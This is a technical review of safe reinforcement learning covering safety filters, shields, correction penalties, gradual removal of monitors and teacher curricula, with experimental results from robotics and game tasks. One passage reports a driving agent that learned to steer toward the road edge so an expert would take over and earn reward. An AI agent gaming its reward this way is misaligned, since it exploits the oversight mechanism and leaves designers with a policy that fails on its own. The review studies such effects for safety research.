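With a constant penalty, proposals of 12 and 5 m/s still earn the same reward. The agent can learn that avoiding correction is better only if it happens to try a speed of 2 m/s or less, and nothing guides it there from 12 m/s. A penalty that grows with the correction makes 11 m/s slightly better than 12, which gives the critic a slope to follow. A common choice is to square the correction, which makes the slope steepest where the proposed speed is furthest from safe.

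In theory, such a penalty should not reduce performance. For every policy, there is another that proposes exactly what the filter would have executed. This second policy drives the same way and earns the same reward without ever incurring the penalty, so the best behaviour is the same with or without it.

In practice, exploration can lead the policy to drive more slowly than it has to. Suppose the policy aims for 2 m/s but its proposals vary around that speed with a standard deviation of 1. Half of them are too fast, and with a weight of 0.1 the squared penalty averages 0.05 per step. With a weight of 2 it averages 1, half of the reward, and the policy can avoid most of it by aiming well below 2 m/s. The penalty is also based on the filter's limit of 2h, not the true limit of 10h, so the policy learns the filter's excess caution.

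A penalty in the reward cannot help when the filter is a layer of the policy, because the penalty's gradient is multiplied by F′, which is still zero. Designers instead add the squared correction directly to the policy's loss. This term pulls an unsafe proposal back to the limit but never past it, and does not account for corrections at later steps. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the total future penalty from the proposed action. Its gradient bypasses the filter and can move proposals into the interior of the safe set if that would avoid later corrections.

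*Safety Filtering While Training* (Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) applied a filter while training quadrotor controllers. According to Markgraf and colleagues, its hardware experiments confirmed an earlier finding that penalties proportional to the correction often work better than constant penalties or none. Zhou and colleagues report that combining filtered actions, penalties and safe resets virtually eliminated safety violations. Because that combination included the filter, the result does not establish that the policy could fly safely without it.

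### How much the penalties reduced interventions

Markgraf and colleagues tested penalties on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a small robot past obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They used A2C and TD3, which has a deterministic policy. The table gives the average number of interventions per run and the return, for a filter in the environment and a squared penalty of increasing weight. Returns closer to zero are better.

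| Task and algorithm | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | 0.01 / −11.5 | 0.03 / −13.2 | 0 / −29.3 | 0 / −45.5 |
| Pendulum, A2C | 170 / −177.1 | 1.0 / −32.9 | 0.5 / −24.6 | 39 / −156.4 |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | 194 / −49.4 | 170 / −49.8 | 64 / −43.8 | 46 / −42.8 |
| Quadrotor, A2C | 200 / −66.1 | 162 / −50.5 | 98 / −52.8 | 80 / −51.5 |
| Obstacles, TD3 | 84 / −34.2 | 86 / −34.2 | 80 / −32.7 | 97 / −48.1 |
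| Obstacles, A2C | 57 / −19.5 | 66 / −22.0 | 97 / −41.3 | 100 / −56.1 |
| Building, TD3 | 17 / −16.1 | 3.1 / −18.7 | 0.4 / −20.0 | 0 / −20.9 |
| Building, A2C | 17 / −14.1 | 13 / −14.1 | 7.3 / −13.9 | 2.2 / −13.4 |

On the quadrotor, penalties improved the policy and made it rely less on the filter. On the pendulum, TD3 hardly needed correcting even without a penalty, and adding one made it worse. A2C performed very poorly without a penalty. Both algorithms had the same filter and reward, so the harm from aliasing does not depend on the task alone.

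In the obstacle task, heavy penalties increased the number of interventions. An obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal, so the best route runs along the edge of what the filter allows. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of weighing performance against safety in this task.

The number of interventions is a rough guide to what would happen without the filter. If the filter never intervened during a run, removing it would not have changed that run. The penalised TD3 policies for the building come close to zero interventions. But the filter was apparently on in all the tests, and the count does not show how large the corrections were. The 46 proposals that the filter still corrected for the quadrotor could be harmless, like 5h, or disastrous, like 12h.

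With TD3, the filter did worse as a policy layer than as part of the environment on every task except the pendulum, unless the designers added one of the remedies. With the better of the two remedies, the policy layer matched or beat the penalised environment version on all four tasks, but training took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long.

The policy with the higher return sometimes relied more on the filter. On the building task with a weight of 2, the second critic achieved a return of −12.6 with about 12 interventions per run, while the penalised environment version achieved −20.9 with none. The second critic's policy is the better choice if the filter stays, but the penalised version is the better candidate for running without it.

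### Agents that did worse without their shield

The most direct evidence of dependence comes from Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022). In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, they trained shielded agents to play a two-player version of Snake and then removed the shields. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake.

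The shield is probabilistic and looks 15 steps ahead. While the snake travels along a corridor, the shield computes the collision risk of each exit from the next crossing. It masks every exit whose risk is above a threshold λ. If no exit's risk is below λ, it masks all but the safest exit.

Masking avoids aliasing, because the agent cannot choose a blocked exit, but it leaves a similar gap in what the agent learns. The agent never experiences the collision that the exit would cause, so its estimate of that exit's value never falls. Könighofer and colleagues expected that an unsafe exit could therefore look like a good option once the shield was removed.

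An "informed" shield is meant to fill the gap. Whenever it blocks an exit, it gives the agent a reward of −100 for that exit, the same as for losing a game. The agent thus receives a penalty for unsafe actions without having to carry them out.

Deep Q-learning agents trained for 270,000 steps without a shield, with an ordinary shield at λ = 0.01, or with an informed shield at λ = 0.01 or λ = 0.5. The main test used a reckless agent, whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent. Each trained policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield at λ = 0.01.

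| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.1 | 96.0 |
| Shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 | 39.1 | 93.3 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 919 | 60.3 | 97.5 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 925 | 45.1 | 96.9 |

All four policies were about equally good with a shield in place. Without one, the agent trained behind an ordinary shield won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without a shield. The agent trained behind the strict informed shield won 78 more games than the ordinary-shield agent, closing a little under half of the gap. During training, however, all the shielded agents had earned more reward than the unshielded one.

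A second agent, whose rewards made it focus on apples and avoid its opponent, gave a similar result. Könighofer and colleagues ran its policy without a shield every 10,000 training steps. The agents trained with a shield had more collisions than the one trained without. The informed shield reduced collisions significantly at λ = 0.01, but at λ = 0.5 it blocked too few actions for the agent to learn much from the penalties.

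Könighofer and colleagues tentatively explain why the penalty was not enough. An unshielded agent receives −100 right after the move that causes a crash. The informed shield gives −100 for entering a corridor where a crash might follow many steps later. This connection between the action and the danger is looser, so it may be harder to learn.

The penalty was also constant. At λ = 0.01, the shield gives −100 both for an exit with a 2% risk of collision and for one that leads to certain death, although a 2% risk of losing 100 points is an expected loss of only 2 points. An agent trained on these penalties learns which exits the shield penalizes but not how dangerous each one is. A penalty proportional to the risk might have worked better, but the experiment did not include one.

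The differences are too large to be chance variation between games, since 1,000 games determine a win rate to within about 3 percentage points. But the table appears to describe one trained policy per method, and training again could give somewhat different numbers. The experiment also used only one kind of game. Unlike the other experiments in this section, though, it measured what happened after the shield was removed. The agent trained without a shield had to crash throughout its training to learn.

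### Shields added before or after training

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) studied the reverse situation, in which an agent learns without a shield and receives one afterwards. They call this post-shielding, and use pre-shielding for agents that have a shield from the start of training. These terms describe when the agent receives the shield, whereas the preemptive and post-posed shields of Alshiekh and colleagues differ in their position within a single step. Pre-shielded and post-shielded agents both had a shield in the final test, so the comparison measures how well the policy and the shield work together.

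The tests covered a random walk, a bouncing ball that the agent has to keep in the air, a car following another car, a voltage converter and an oil pump. The pre-shielded agents generally did better than the post-shielded ones. In the car-following task, where the car has to stay as close as possible to the one in front without crashing, the pre-shielded agent scored 6,912 (lower is better). A post-shielded agent scored 11,371, or 65% more, and the shield intervened 13.5 times per run.

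Brorholt and colleagues explain that a pre-shielded agent learns the best behaviour that the shield permits. A post-shielded agent may have built its strategy on actions that the shield forbids, and when the shield replaces some of those actions, the rest of the strategy no longer fits. They also tried to repair the post-shielded agent by choosing replacement actions with low cost, but this reduced the total cost by only 5%, to 10,768, so the problem was mostly in the policy.

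In Snake, by contrast, the agent that had trained without a shield adapted immediately when given one and won 913 games. It probably adapted better than the car because it had already learned more about safety. It lost 100 points for losing a game and gained 100 for winning, so its own policy already avoided most of the moves that the shield would block. The car in this comparison had trained with a penalty of only 10 for a crash, in a task where the total cost runs into the thousands. Brorholt and colleagues found that larger penalties made unshielded agents safer, but not reliably safe.

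With pre-shielding, the agent learned faster. Its strategy for the bouncing ball was also significantly simpler, because it never explored the unsafe states. But if an engineer removed the shield and the ball entered one of those states, the agent would have to act in a situation it had never met in training. A penalty for corrections can teach the agent not to propose unsafe actions from the states it visits, but it gives the agent no practice in recovering from the states the shield kept it out of.

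## Removing the monitor gradually

A policy that learns behind a monitor never sees what its unsafe proposals would have led to. An engineer can change this by switching the monitor off some of the time while the policy is still learning. In the simplest version, a probability p controls the switch:

1. Training starts with p = 1, so the monitor checks every proposed action.
2. At each step, the monitor is on with probability p. If it is on, it corrects unsafe proposals as usual. If it is off, the proposed action goes straight to the environment.
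3. The learning algorithm updates the policy with the resulting reward, including the penalty for any violation.
4. The algorithm lowers p slightly and returns to step 2, until p reaches 0.

### What partial protection teaches

Suppose the vehicle is 1 metre from the wall, where the barrier filter caps its speed at 2 m/s. The reward is the executed speed, minus 100 if the vehicle crashes. The table gives the average reward for one step.

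| Proposed speed (m/s) | p = 1 | p = 0.9 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | −8.2 | −100 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the filter always on, action aliasing makes the three proposals equally good. If the filter is off one step in ten, a proposal of 12 m/s earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8.2 on average, so the policy has a reason to slow down. It has no reason to slow to 2 m/s, because 5 m/s is also safe and earns more. Partial exposure can therefore teach the policy the true limit of 10 m/s, whereas a penalty for corrections would have taught it the filter's cautious limit of 2 m/s.

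Removing the monitor gradually causes real crashes, because the policy learns that 12 m/s is dangerous only by hitting the wall at that speed. Less exposure means fewer crashes but also a weaker training signal. At p = 0.999, a proposal of 12 m/s earns 1.9 on average, barely less than a safe one, and only one in every 1,000 such proposals leads to a crash.

### Fading out a shield in six grid tasks

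Carr, Junges and colleagues tested gradual removal on six grid tasks in which the agent cannot observe its exact state (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, 2022). In Obstacle, the agent must find the exit of a maze without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it, and it notices traps only when standing on them. In Refuel, a rover with noisy sensors must cross the grid before its battery runs out. In Rocks, the agent must collect valuable rocks and leave dangerous ones. In Evade and Avoid, it must reach a goal without meeting other robots, and in Intercept, it must catch a robot before it escapes.

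The shield tracks every state the agent might be in. It blocks any action that could lead from one of those states to a violation or a dead end. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Computing the shield took between 2 and 167 seconds per task.

The agents learned with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, or runs of the task. In two of the four conditions, the shield was fully on for the first 1,000 episodes. After that, it either disappeared at once or faded out as p fell from 1 to 0.

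| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

The caption in the published version describes these figures as violations "per episode", but it also states that an episode can contain at most one violation, so they are probably the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks. If so, the agent without a shield failed in 63% of its training episodes. The agent failed in 47% of the remaining 4,000 episodes after sudden removal, compared with 0.7% during gradual removal.

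Carr and colleagues do not state how many episodes the last column covers, so its figures are useful only for comparing the agents. Agents whose shield was removed gradually had about 1% as many violations as those whose shield was removed suddenly, and about 0.5% as many as those that never had a shield. They still averaged five violations per task, or 30 across the six tasks, and all 30 could have come from one task. Carr and colleagues write in the abstract that the agents "remain safe" once the shield is off, but they acknowledge in the text that gradual removal cannot prevent violations completely.

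After gradual removal, the agent also earned about as much reward as one that kept its shield. Early success probably explains part of this, because an agent that reaches the goal behind a shield has found at least one safe way there. In Obstacle, an agent moving at random crashes after about 12 steps without the shield, but with it reaches the exit after about 47. In Avoid, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the patrolling robots never visit, which earned −100 when 991 was possible.

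### What the grid experiment leaves open

Carr and colleagues write that p falls "by learning rate α", but they don't give a value for α or say whether the shield switches on or off at every step or once per episode. If p fell slowly, the shield was still on for much of the last 4,000 episodes, which would help explain why there were only 27 violations. The policy would also have had far more training with the shield on than the policy that lost its shield at episode 1,000.

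A fairer comparison would keep the shield fully on for as long as the fade lasts and then remove it all at once. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that fading the shield out worked better than removing it early, but it can't separate the effect of partial exposure from the effect of extra time with the shield on.

After the shield was gone, a separate program called the state estimator still gave the agents in the removal experiment the set of states they might be in. The estimator uses the same partial model of the environment as the shield, so the agents still had information from that model after the check on their actions was gradually removed. Carr and colleagues note that an agent trained with the estimator cannot run without it.

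They recommend removing the shield in some applications, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical and the shield can be stricter than the task requires. In Refuel, for example, an agent with fewer than 13 steps per episode did better without the shield, because it could risk running out of fuel to reach the goal in time. Removing the shield also makes the policy easier to analyse mathematically, since the analysis no longer has to include the shield.

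### Why the Snake agents depended on their shields

These results seem to contradict those of Könighofer and colleagues, whose Snake agents did worse without a shield if they had trained with one. In the grid tasks, even removing the shield suddenly led to only half as many violations as training without one.

The most likely reason is that the grid agents kept learning. They had 4,000 episodes to correct bad habits after the shield began to be phased out, whereas the Snake agents stopped learning when their shields were removed. An agent that starts out dependent on its shield can still recover if it has time to experience the consequences of its own actions.

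A shield can also help more when agents learn poorly without one. In Snake, the unshielded agent was already a strong player, but in the grid tasks, rewards were rare and unshielded agents often failed to learn.

The learning algorithms may have mattered too. Deep Q-learning, which the Snake agents used, can keep a high value estimate for an action that the shield always blocked. With REINFORCE, actions the agent never gets to try tend to become less likely as successful ones become more likely. However, Carr and colleagues also removed shields from deep Q-learning agents and report that their observations generally hold for other algorithms, although their violation counts cover only REINFORCE.

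A direct test would be to let the Snake agents keep learning while their shields are gradually removed. If they caught up with the unshielded agent, continued learning would be the best explanation.

### What happens to the guarantee

A perfect monitor guarantees safety only while p = 1. Suppose the policy proposes an unsafe action in 1% of steps, independently of what happened before. If the monitor switches on or off at every step, the chance of executing at least one unsafe action in 100 steps is

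1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − p))¹⁰⁰

The table compares this with a monitor that is on or off for the whole run.

| p | New draw at every step | One draw per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 32% |
| 0 | 63% | 63% |

One draw per run is safer because the unsafe actions cluster in fewer runs. It also avoids turning the monitor back on in the middle of a run, when it may be too late to help. In the vehicle example with gradual braking, a single unchecked step can leave the vehicle 2 cells from the wall at speed 3. No action can then prevent the crash, even if the monitor is back on at the next step.

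If the policy did not improve at all while p fell evenly from 1 to 0 over 4,000 runs, nearly 1,500 of those runs would contain an unsafe action. To keep the risk low, the policy has to become safer as the monitor withdraws. If q is the share of steps with an unsafe proposal and r is the highest acceptable share of steps with an unsafe executed action, then

q × (1 − p) ≤ r

An engineer can estimate q before taking any risk, because a monitor that is fully on intervenes on every unsafe proposal. If q is 0.2% and r is 0.01%, p must stay at 0.95 or higher. Removing the monitor completely requires q to be at most 0.01%. About 30,000 independent steps without an intervention would give 95% confidence of that. The estimate covers only the situations the agent meets with the monitor on, and the agent may face others after the monitor is removed.

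### A teacher that chooses the interventions

Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, prove a similar link between interventions during training and safety afterwards. In their method, CISR, a program called the teacher protects a learning agent called the student. The teacher has several kinds of intervention, each with a set of trigger states and a rule for moving the student from there to a safe state. The teacher does not need to know how to do the student's task. It cannot help after training, much as a motion-capture system in a laboratory cannot prevent a robot's collisions outside.

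The student must maximise its reward while keeping its expected number of interventions per run below a limit τ. Suppose τ = 0.1. Until the student first enters a trigger state, a run with the teacher is identical to one without it. A student that meets the limit therefore enters a trigger state in at most 10% of runs, with or without the teacher. If it can reach danger only through a trigger state, its chance of failing without the teacher is also at most 10%. When the teacher cannot prevent every failure, the theorem adds a second limit for the failures that remain.

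The student is safe during training as long as the trigger states surround the unsafe ones, so that it cannot reach an unsafe state without triggering a rescue. Safety after training is harder to guarantee, because the guarantee applies only to policies that meet the limit on interventions, and the learning algorithm may not find such a policy.

The schedule is a sequence of interventions, with conditions for moving from one to the next. The teacher moves on when the student's average reward is above one threshold and its rate of excess interventions is below another. To find good thresholds, the teacher trains one student after another, compares their final rewards, and uses a statistical search to choose the next schedule.

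In a grid version of crossing a frozen lake, the student slips sideways on 20% of its moves. When it comes too close to a hole, a "soft" reset returns it to where it was one step earlier, and a "hard" reset returns it to the start. The table shows how often students crossed the lake without the teacher after training.

| Supervision during training | Success without the teacher | Failures during training |
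|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 3,076 |
| Soft reset one cell from a hole | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset two cells from a hole | 82.7% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0% | 0 |
| Earlier adaptive schedule ("Bandit") | 57.4% | 0 |
| Schedule found by CISR | 96.0% | 0 |

The best schedule began with soft resets and later switched to hard ones. With soft resets, the student soon found the goal, but it could recover from mistakes that would end a real attempt. Hard resets made mistakes as disruptive as they would be without the teacher, but a student trained only with hard resets never explored far enough to find the goal. The teacher protected the student until training ended, and the schedule changed only the consequences of an intervention.

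The second task was to land a simulated spacecraft. The teacher kept it within a narrow funnel above the landing pad at first, and later within a wide one. Students trained with CISR failed an average of 1.6 times during training, compared with 1,229 times for students that trained without a teacher. Their final policies were no safer, however. On their own after training, they landed successfully in 88.4% of attempts and failed in 10.5%, compared with 90.1% and 7.9% for the students that never had a teacher.

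Finding the schedule also requires training many students. Turchetta and colleagues used 30 for the lake and about 140 for the spacecraft. They scored each schedule by testing the finished students without protection, and any failures in those tests add to the total. A designer could find the schedule in simulation and then use it on a physical machine. The spacecraft schedule also worked for students with noisy sensors or a smaller neural network, which supports this approach, although those tests were still in simulation.

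*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) uses rules of thumb instead of a search to change the student's safety budget during training, so it needs no earlier generation of students.

### An expert that takes over less often

The number of interventions can also fall without a planned sequence. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated car with an expert policy on standby. At each step, the expert takes over and executes its own action if its probability of choosing the agent's proposed action is below a threshold η.

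With each takeover, the algorithm also lowers its value estimates for the agent's own actions in that state and raises them for the expert's actions. The agent can therefore learn that an action is bad without executing it, which it could not do when p alone controlled the monitor.

A Lagrange multiplier limits the expected number of takeovers per episode to C, which stays fixed throughout training. The actual number of takeovers starts high and falls as the agent learns to propose actions that the expert accepts.

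When Peng and colleagues removed the limit, the agent learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, because the expert would then take over and earn the reward. Without the expert, this agent completed none of its test drives. With the limit, the agent completed 85% of its drives on unfamiliar roads without the expert, almost the same as the expert's 86%. The best of the three ordinary safe learning methods in the comparison, a Lagrangian one, completed 65%.

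The agent was still not safe by a strict standard. Its average cost was 0.56 per test drive, where each collision adds 1 to the cost. It had fewer accidents than the expert that taught it, whose average cost was 1.26. A policy trained only to copy recorded expert drives had an average cost of 0.13, but it drove at about half the agent's speed and completed only 57% of its drives.

Peng and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected number of failures during training, with later failures counting for less:

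ε / (1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK / (1 − γ))

Here ε is the highest chance that the expert makes an unsafe move in one step, and K measures how wide a range of actions the expert accepts. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.0001, η = 0.1 and K = 1, the bound is 1.1 failures, which is too loose to be much use for a single run. The bound still shows why the expert's quality matters. In the experiments, experts that completed only 60% or 30% of their drives led to more accidents during training and worse final policies.

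A human can also act as the expert. In a preliminary trial on one map, a person supervised the car and took over when necessary. The agent reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 steps, while the Lagrangian method needed 185,000 steps for a similar result.

### Passing on the shield's knowledge in phases

*Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey) transfers the monitor's knowledge to the policy at regular intervals. The paper illustrates the need for this with a robot that has to walk past a volcano. The shortest route takes four moves and runs beside the crater, while a detour takes eight. Without a monitor, a few early falls may teach the robot to take the detour. A monitor lets it find the short route, but the robot may not learn to avoid the crater on its own.

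Each round of training has three phases. The agent first explores with a shield that learns from past failures to recognise and block unsafe actions. The algorithm records each blocked action with a penalty. The main policy then learns only from the executed actions. In the last phase, a second policy learns from both executed and blocked actions, and the algorithm trains the main policy to imitate the second policy in states where the shield intervened. The main policy is meant to stay the same in other states.

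On four simulated balancing and landing tasks, the method had fewer failures during training than standard algorithms with penalties for violations. The reduction was sometimes small. On the pole-balancing task with two possible moves, 715 of 1,408 episodes failed, compared with 813 of 1,510 for standard PPO. A shield that starts with no knowledge has to learn from failures, so it cannot prevent the early ones.

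Dey and colleagues never removed the shield, so their experiments measure only how the policy and the shield perform together. Their method might prepare a policy to act without the shield, because it explicitly teaches the policy about the actions the shield blocked.

### Schedules tied to time or to performance

In the six grid tasks, the shield starts to fade after 1,000 episodes, whatever the agent has learned by then. A fixed schedule like this is easy to implement and needs no extra measurements, but it can remove the protection before the policy is ready to act safely without it. For the hopping robot whose monitor intervened at every step, a fixed schedule would have handed control to a policy that had never controlled the robot.

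A schedule tied to performance would have kept the hopping robot's monitor on. But such a schedule needs a suitable measure of performance, and reward alone is a poor one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces software that applies a shield at every step of training. In one of its experiments, an agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward on a grid with lava but kept violating the safety requirement throughout training.

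The number of interventions is more informative, but it can also mislead, because an agent that stands still may never need a correction. The teacher in Turchetta and colleagues' method therefore checks both the reward and the number of interventions before it changes the intervention. A student that does nothing fails the reward threshold, and one that succeeds only because the teacher keeps correcting it fails the intervention threshold.

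Adapting to the student does not guarantee a better result. On the frozen lake, the earlier adaptive schedule led to a success rate of 57.4%, compared with 85.0% for a single soft reset that never changed. According to Turchetta and colleagues, the earlier schedule had to try different interventions on every new student, while theirs could use what it had learned from previous students.

Some monitors respond to the agent's situation at each step and have no planned end date. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), an expert takes control of a car when predicted danger, which the paper calls "fear", rises above an adaptive threshold. The method also trains the agent on the expert's actions, giving them more weight when it estimates that they are much better than the agent's own. The expert can step back as the agent improves and return when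 the agent meets an unfamiliar situation, which a schedule that only lowers p does not allow.

None of these experiments compares a time-based schedule with a performance-based one on the same task. An engineer could combine the two by lowering p at a fixed rate only while the intervention rate stays below a limit, and raising p again if the intervention rate climbs. When p is below 1, the count would have to include unsafe proposals that the monitor doesn't correct, so the monitor would still have to check every action.

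## Training a policy to do without its monitor

Gradual removal teaches a policy about unsafe actions by letting some of them happen. Other methods keep the monitor on until training ends and then remove it all at once. With these methods, no violations occur during training, so the training signal has to teach the policy to stop triggering the monitor.

These methods rely on the same fact as the proof of Turchetta and colleagues: a run with no interventions would have gone the same way without the monitor. For a policy that starts from the same states in both cases, this gives

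P(failure without the monitor) ≤ P(failure with the monitor) + P(at least one intervention)

where each probability refers to a whole run. The true risk can be far below this limit, as it is for the vehicle that always proposes a speed of 5h.

### Ending the run at the first intervention

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method built around a backup policy μ. The backup can be useless at the task, as long as it is safe when it starts from the states where runs begin. For a small wheeled robot, the backup could be to brake.

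The monitor measures how much riskier the proposed action is than the backup's:

A(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ)

Q̄(s, a) estimates the probability of failure if the robot takes action a in state s and the backup then takes over, with later failures counting for less. The advantage A is the amount by which this exceeds the probability of failure if the backup takes over immediately. The monitor intervenes if A exceeds a threshold η. Suppose the backup would fail with probability 0.02 from the present state, and η is 0.05. The monitor allows an action that raises the probability to 0.03, because the advantage is only 0.01, but blocks one that raises it to 0.10, because the advantage is 0.08.

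A monitor could instead block every action whose total risk exceeds some limit, as Conservative Safety Critics does with its critic. The two rules differ when the robot is already in danger. If it is sliding towards a wall and even the backup would fail with probability 0.9, a limit of 0.1 on total risk rules out every action. The advantage rule still allows any action that is at most 0.05 worse than the backup, so the policy can look for ways to avoid the wall that the backup doesn't use.

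When the monitor intervenes, the backup takes control of the real robot, but the learning algorithm's record of the run ends with the blocked action and a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the lost future reward usually matters more than the −1. With γ = 0.99, a policy that earns 0.5 at every step can expect a discounted total of 50, and an intervention loses whatever remains of it. Ending the record there also removes the incentive that Peng and colleagues found, where the agent provoked takeovers to benefit from the expert's driving.

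Wagener and colleagues call this altered task the surrogate problem. It has no separate safety constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. Turchetta and colleagues' curriculum method also discourages interventions, but it needs an algorithm for constrained problems.

Solving the surrogate problem is guaranteed to produce a policy that is safe without the monitor only if every state with a blocked action also has an allowed one. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for 20 steps while it climbs a ramp, and at the top the monitor blocks every possible action. With γ = 0.99, climbing has a discounted return of about 17, including the −1 penalty, while staying at the bottom for 0.1 per step has a return of 10. The optimal policy is therefore to climb, and without the monitor the robot falls off the top. A larger penalty would fix this example, but for any finite penalty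 there are tasks where the earlier rewards outweigh it.

The advantage rule avoids this problem when the policy and the backup choose from the same actions. The action with the lowest estimated risk never has a higher estimated risk than the backup's action, so the monitor never blocks it. If the backup is an external kill switch that the policy cannot operate, the designer has to check the condition separately.

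### How much risk removal adds

Wagener and colleagues prove one bound for training and another for the policy running without its monitor. F is the probability of failure, with a failure at step t weighted by γᵗ.

With the monitor: F ≤ Q̄₀ + min(σ + η, 2γ) / (1 − γ)

Without the monitor: F ≤ Q̄₀ + min(σ + η, 2γ) / (1 − γ) + ε

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q̄₀ | Estimated probability of failure if the backup is in control from the start |
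| η | Extra risk that the monitor allows at each step |
| σ | The most by which Q̄ for an action may fall short of the discounted average of Q̄ over the states that follow it |
| ε | How far the policy's total reward in the surrogate problem is from the best possible |
| γ | Discount factor |

The first bound holds for every policy that the algorithm tries, however bad, so removing the monitor adds at most ε. The best policy for the surrogate problem never triggers the monitor, because a policy that triggers it with probability p loses at least p compared with one that swaps the blocked actions for allowed ones. If a policy's total loss is at most ε, then p is also at most ε, and the inequality at the start of this section gives the bound on what removal adds.

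The bounds are often too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, the threshold counts 100 times over, because the policy may take a little extra risk at every step. If Q̄₀ is 0.01 and σ is 0, a threshold of 0.0005 gives a limit of 0.06 during training. A threshold of 0.01 gives 1.01, which says nothing about a probability. (The cap of 2γ matters only when the bound already exceeds 1, unless γ is below a third.) The proof contains a tighter version,

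F ≤ ((1 − γ)Q̄₀ + σ + η) / (1 − γ + σ + η)

for small σ and η, which gives 0.505 in the second case.

Errors in the risk estimates grow in the same way. If the largest error in a learned Q̄ is 0.001, σ can rise by 0.00199, which adds about 0.2 to the simpler bound. Planning ahead reduces σ, because each step of exact look-ahead multiplies it by γ.

The ε term is even more restrictive. When rewards go up to 1 per step, the total can reach 100. A policy that earns 99 when the best possible is 100 would normally count as excellent, but its ε is 1, so the bound again guarantees nothing. A larger penalty for interventions would help, because the general form of the theorem divides ε by the penalty. A penalty of 10 would reduce the added risk from 1 to 0.1 if the algorithm still came within 1 of the best score.

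Designers usually don't know the best possible score, so they can't calculate ε. But they can count how often the monitor intervenes on the finished policy, which directly measures the probability that ε is a proxy for.

Discounting also weakens the guarantee for long runs, because late failures barely count towards F.

The last bound concerns reward. Compared with any other policy, SAILR's loses at most

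2P / (1 − γ) + ε

where P is the discounted probability that the other policy would trigger the monitor. With γ = 0.99, a P of 1% allows a loss of 2 out of a possible 100. If the best policy would trigger the monitor half the time, the bound allows the loss of all 100. SAILR never learns what lies beyond a blocked action, so it can miss a good strategy that passes through a state the monitor considers risky.

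### A monitor that looked only one step ahead

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots, using PPO to train them. A point robot earned reward for following a circle at high speed but had to stay in a region smaller than the circle. A half-cheetah, a two-legged robot that runs in a two-dimensional simulation, earned reward for speed but had to keep one body part within a range of heights.

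On the point robot, where the backup policy was to brake, SAILR was safer than CPO and two Lagrangian methods both during and after training, and it earned more reward. This held whether the risk estimates came from a neural network, an accurate model or a biased model. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the other methods, and its final reward was comparable to CPO's.

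The half-cheetah experiments also show that a monitor can keep a robot safe during training without teaching it to be safe on its own. One simple monitor predicted the height after the next step and intervened if it was outside a slightly narrowed range. The robot never violated its constraint in training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once the monitor was removed. Wagener and colleagues think the monitor's rule probably left some states, like the top of the ramp, with no allowed action. When the monitor planned several steps ahead, the final policies were consistently safe without it.

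### Learning from violations that never happen

SAILR gives the same −1 for every intervention, whether the blocked action was slightly too risky or disastrous. S-3PO, the monitor-guided successor to SCPO, varies the signal according to how much danger the monitor prevented (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Learn With Imagination*).

The monitor is the implicit safe set algorithm, which judges actions by an energy function φ that is positive when the robot is in danger. After each step, S-3PO compares the simulated result of the proposed action with that of the executed one:

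imagined cost = φ(state after the proposed action) − φ(state after the executed action)

For the vehicle, φ is the negative of its distance to the wall. At 1 metre from the wall, a proposal of 12 m/s would take it 0.2 metres past the wall, so φ would be 0.2. The monitor lowers the speed to 10 m/s, which gives a φ of 0, and the imagined cost is 0.2. A proposal of 15 m/s has an imagined cost of 0.5, although the monitor also corrects it to 10 m/s. The imagined cost therefore distinguishes proposals that action aliasing would make equal. A proposal of 5 m/s needs no correction and has an imagined cost of 0.

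The size of a correction would also separate 12 from 15 m/s, but it can be a poor measure of danger. If the monitor corrects a car's steering by 5 degrees at both walking pace and motorway speed, the corrections are equal, but the faster car would have been in much more danger without one. In a test with a point robot and four hazards, the imagined cost led to fewer violations than a cost based on the size of the correction.

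S-3PO then applies SCPO's update with the imagined cost in place of the real one. It constrains the expected largest imagined cost in a run to zero, instead of treating that cost as a penalty that reward can outweigh. When no update satisfies the constraint, S-3PO uses a fallback rule like SCPO's, except that early in training it lowers the imagined cost even if this reduces reward.
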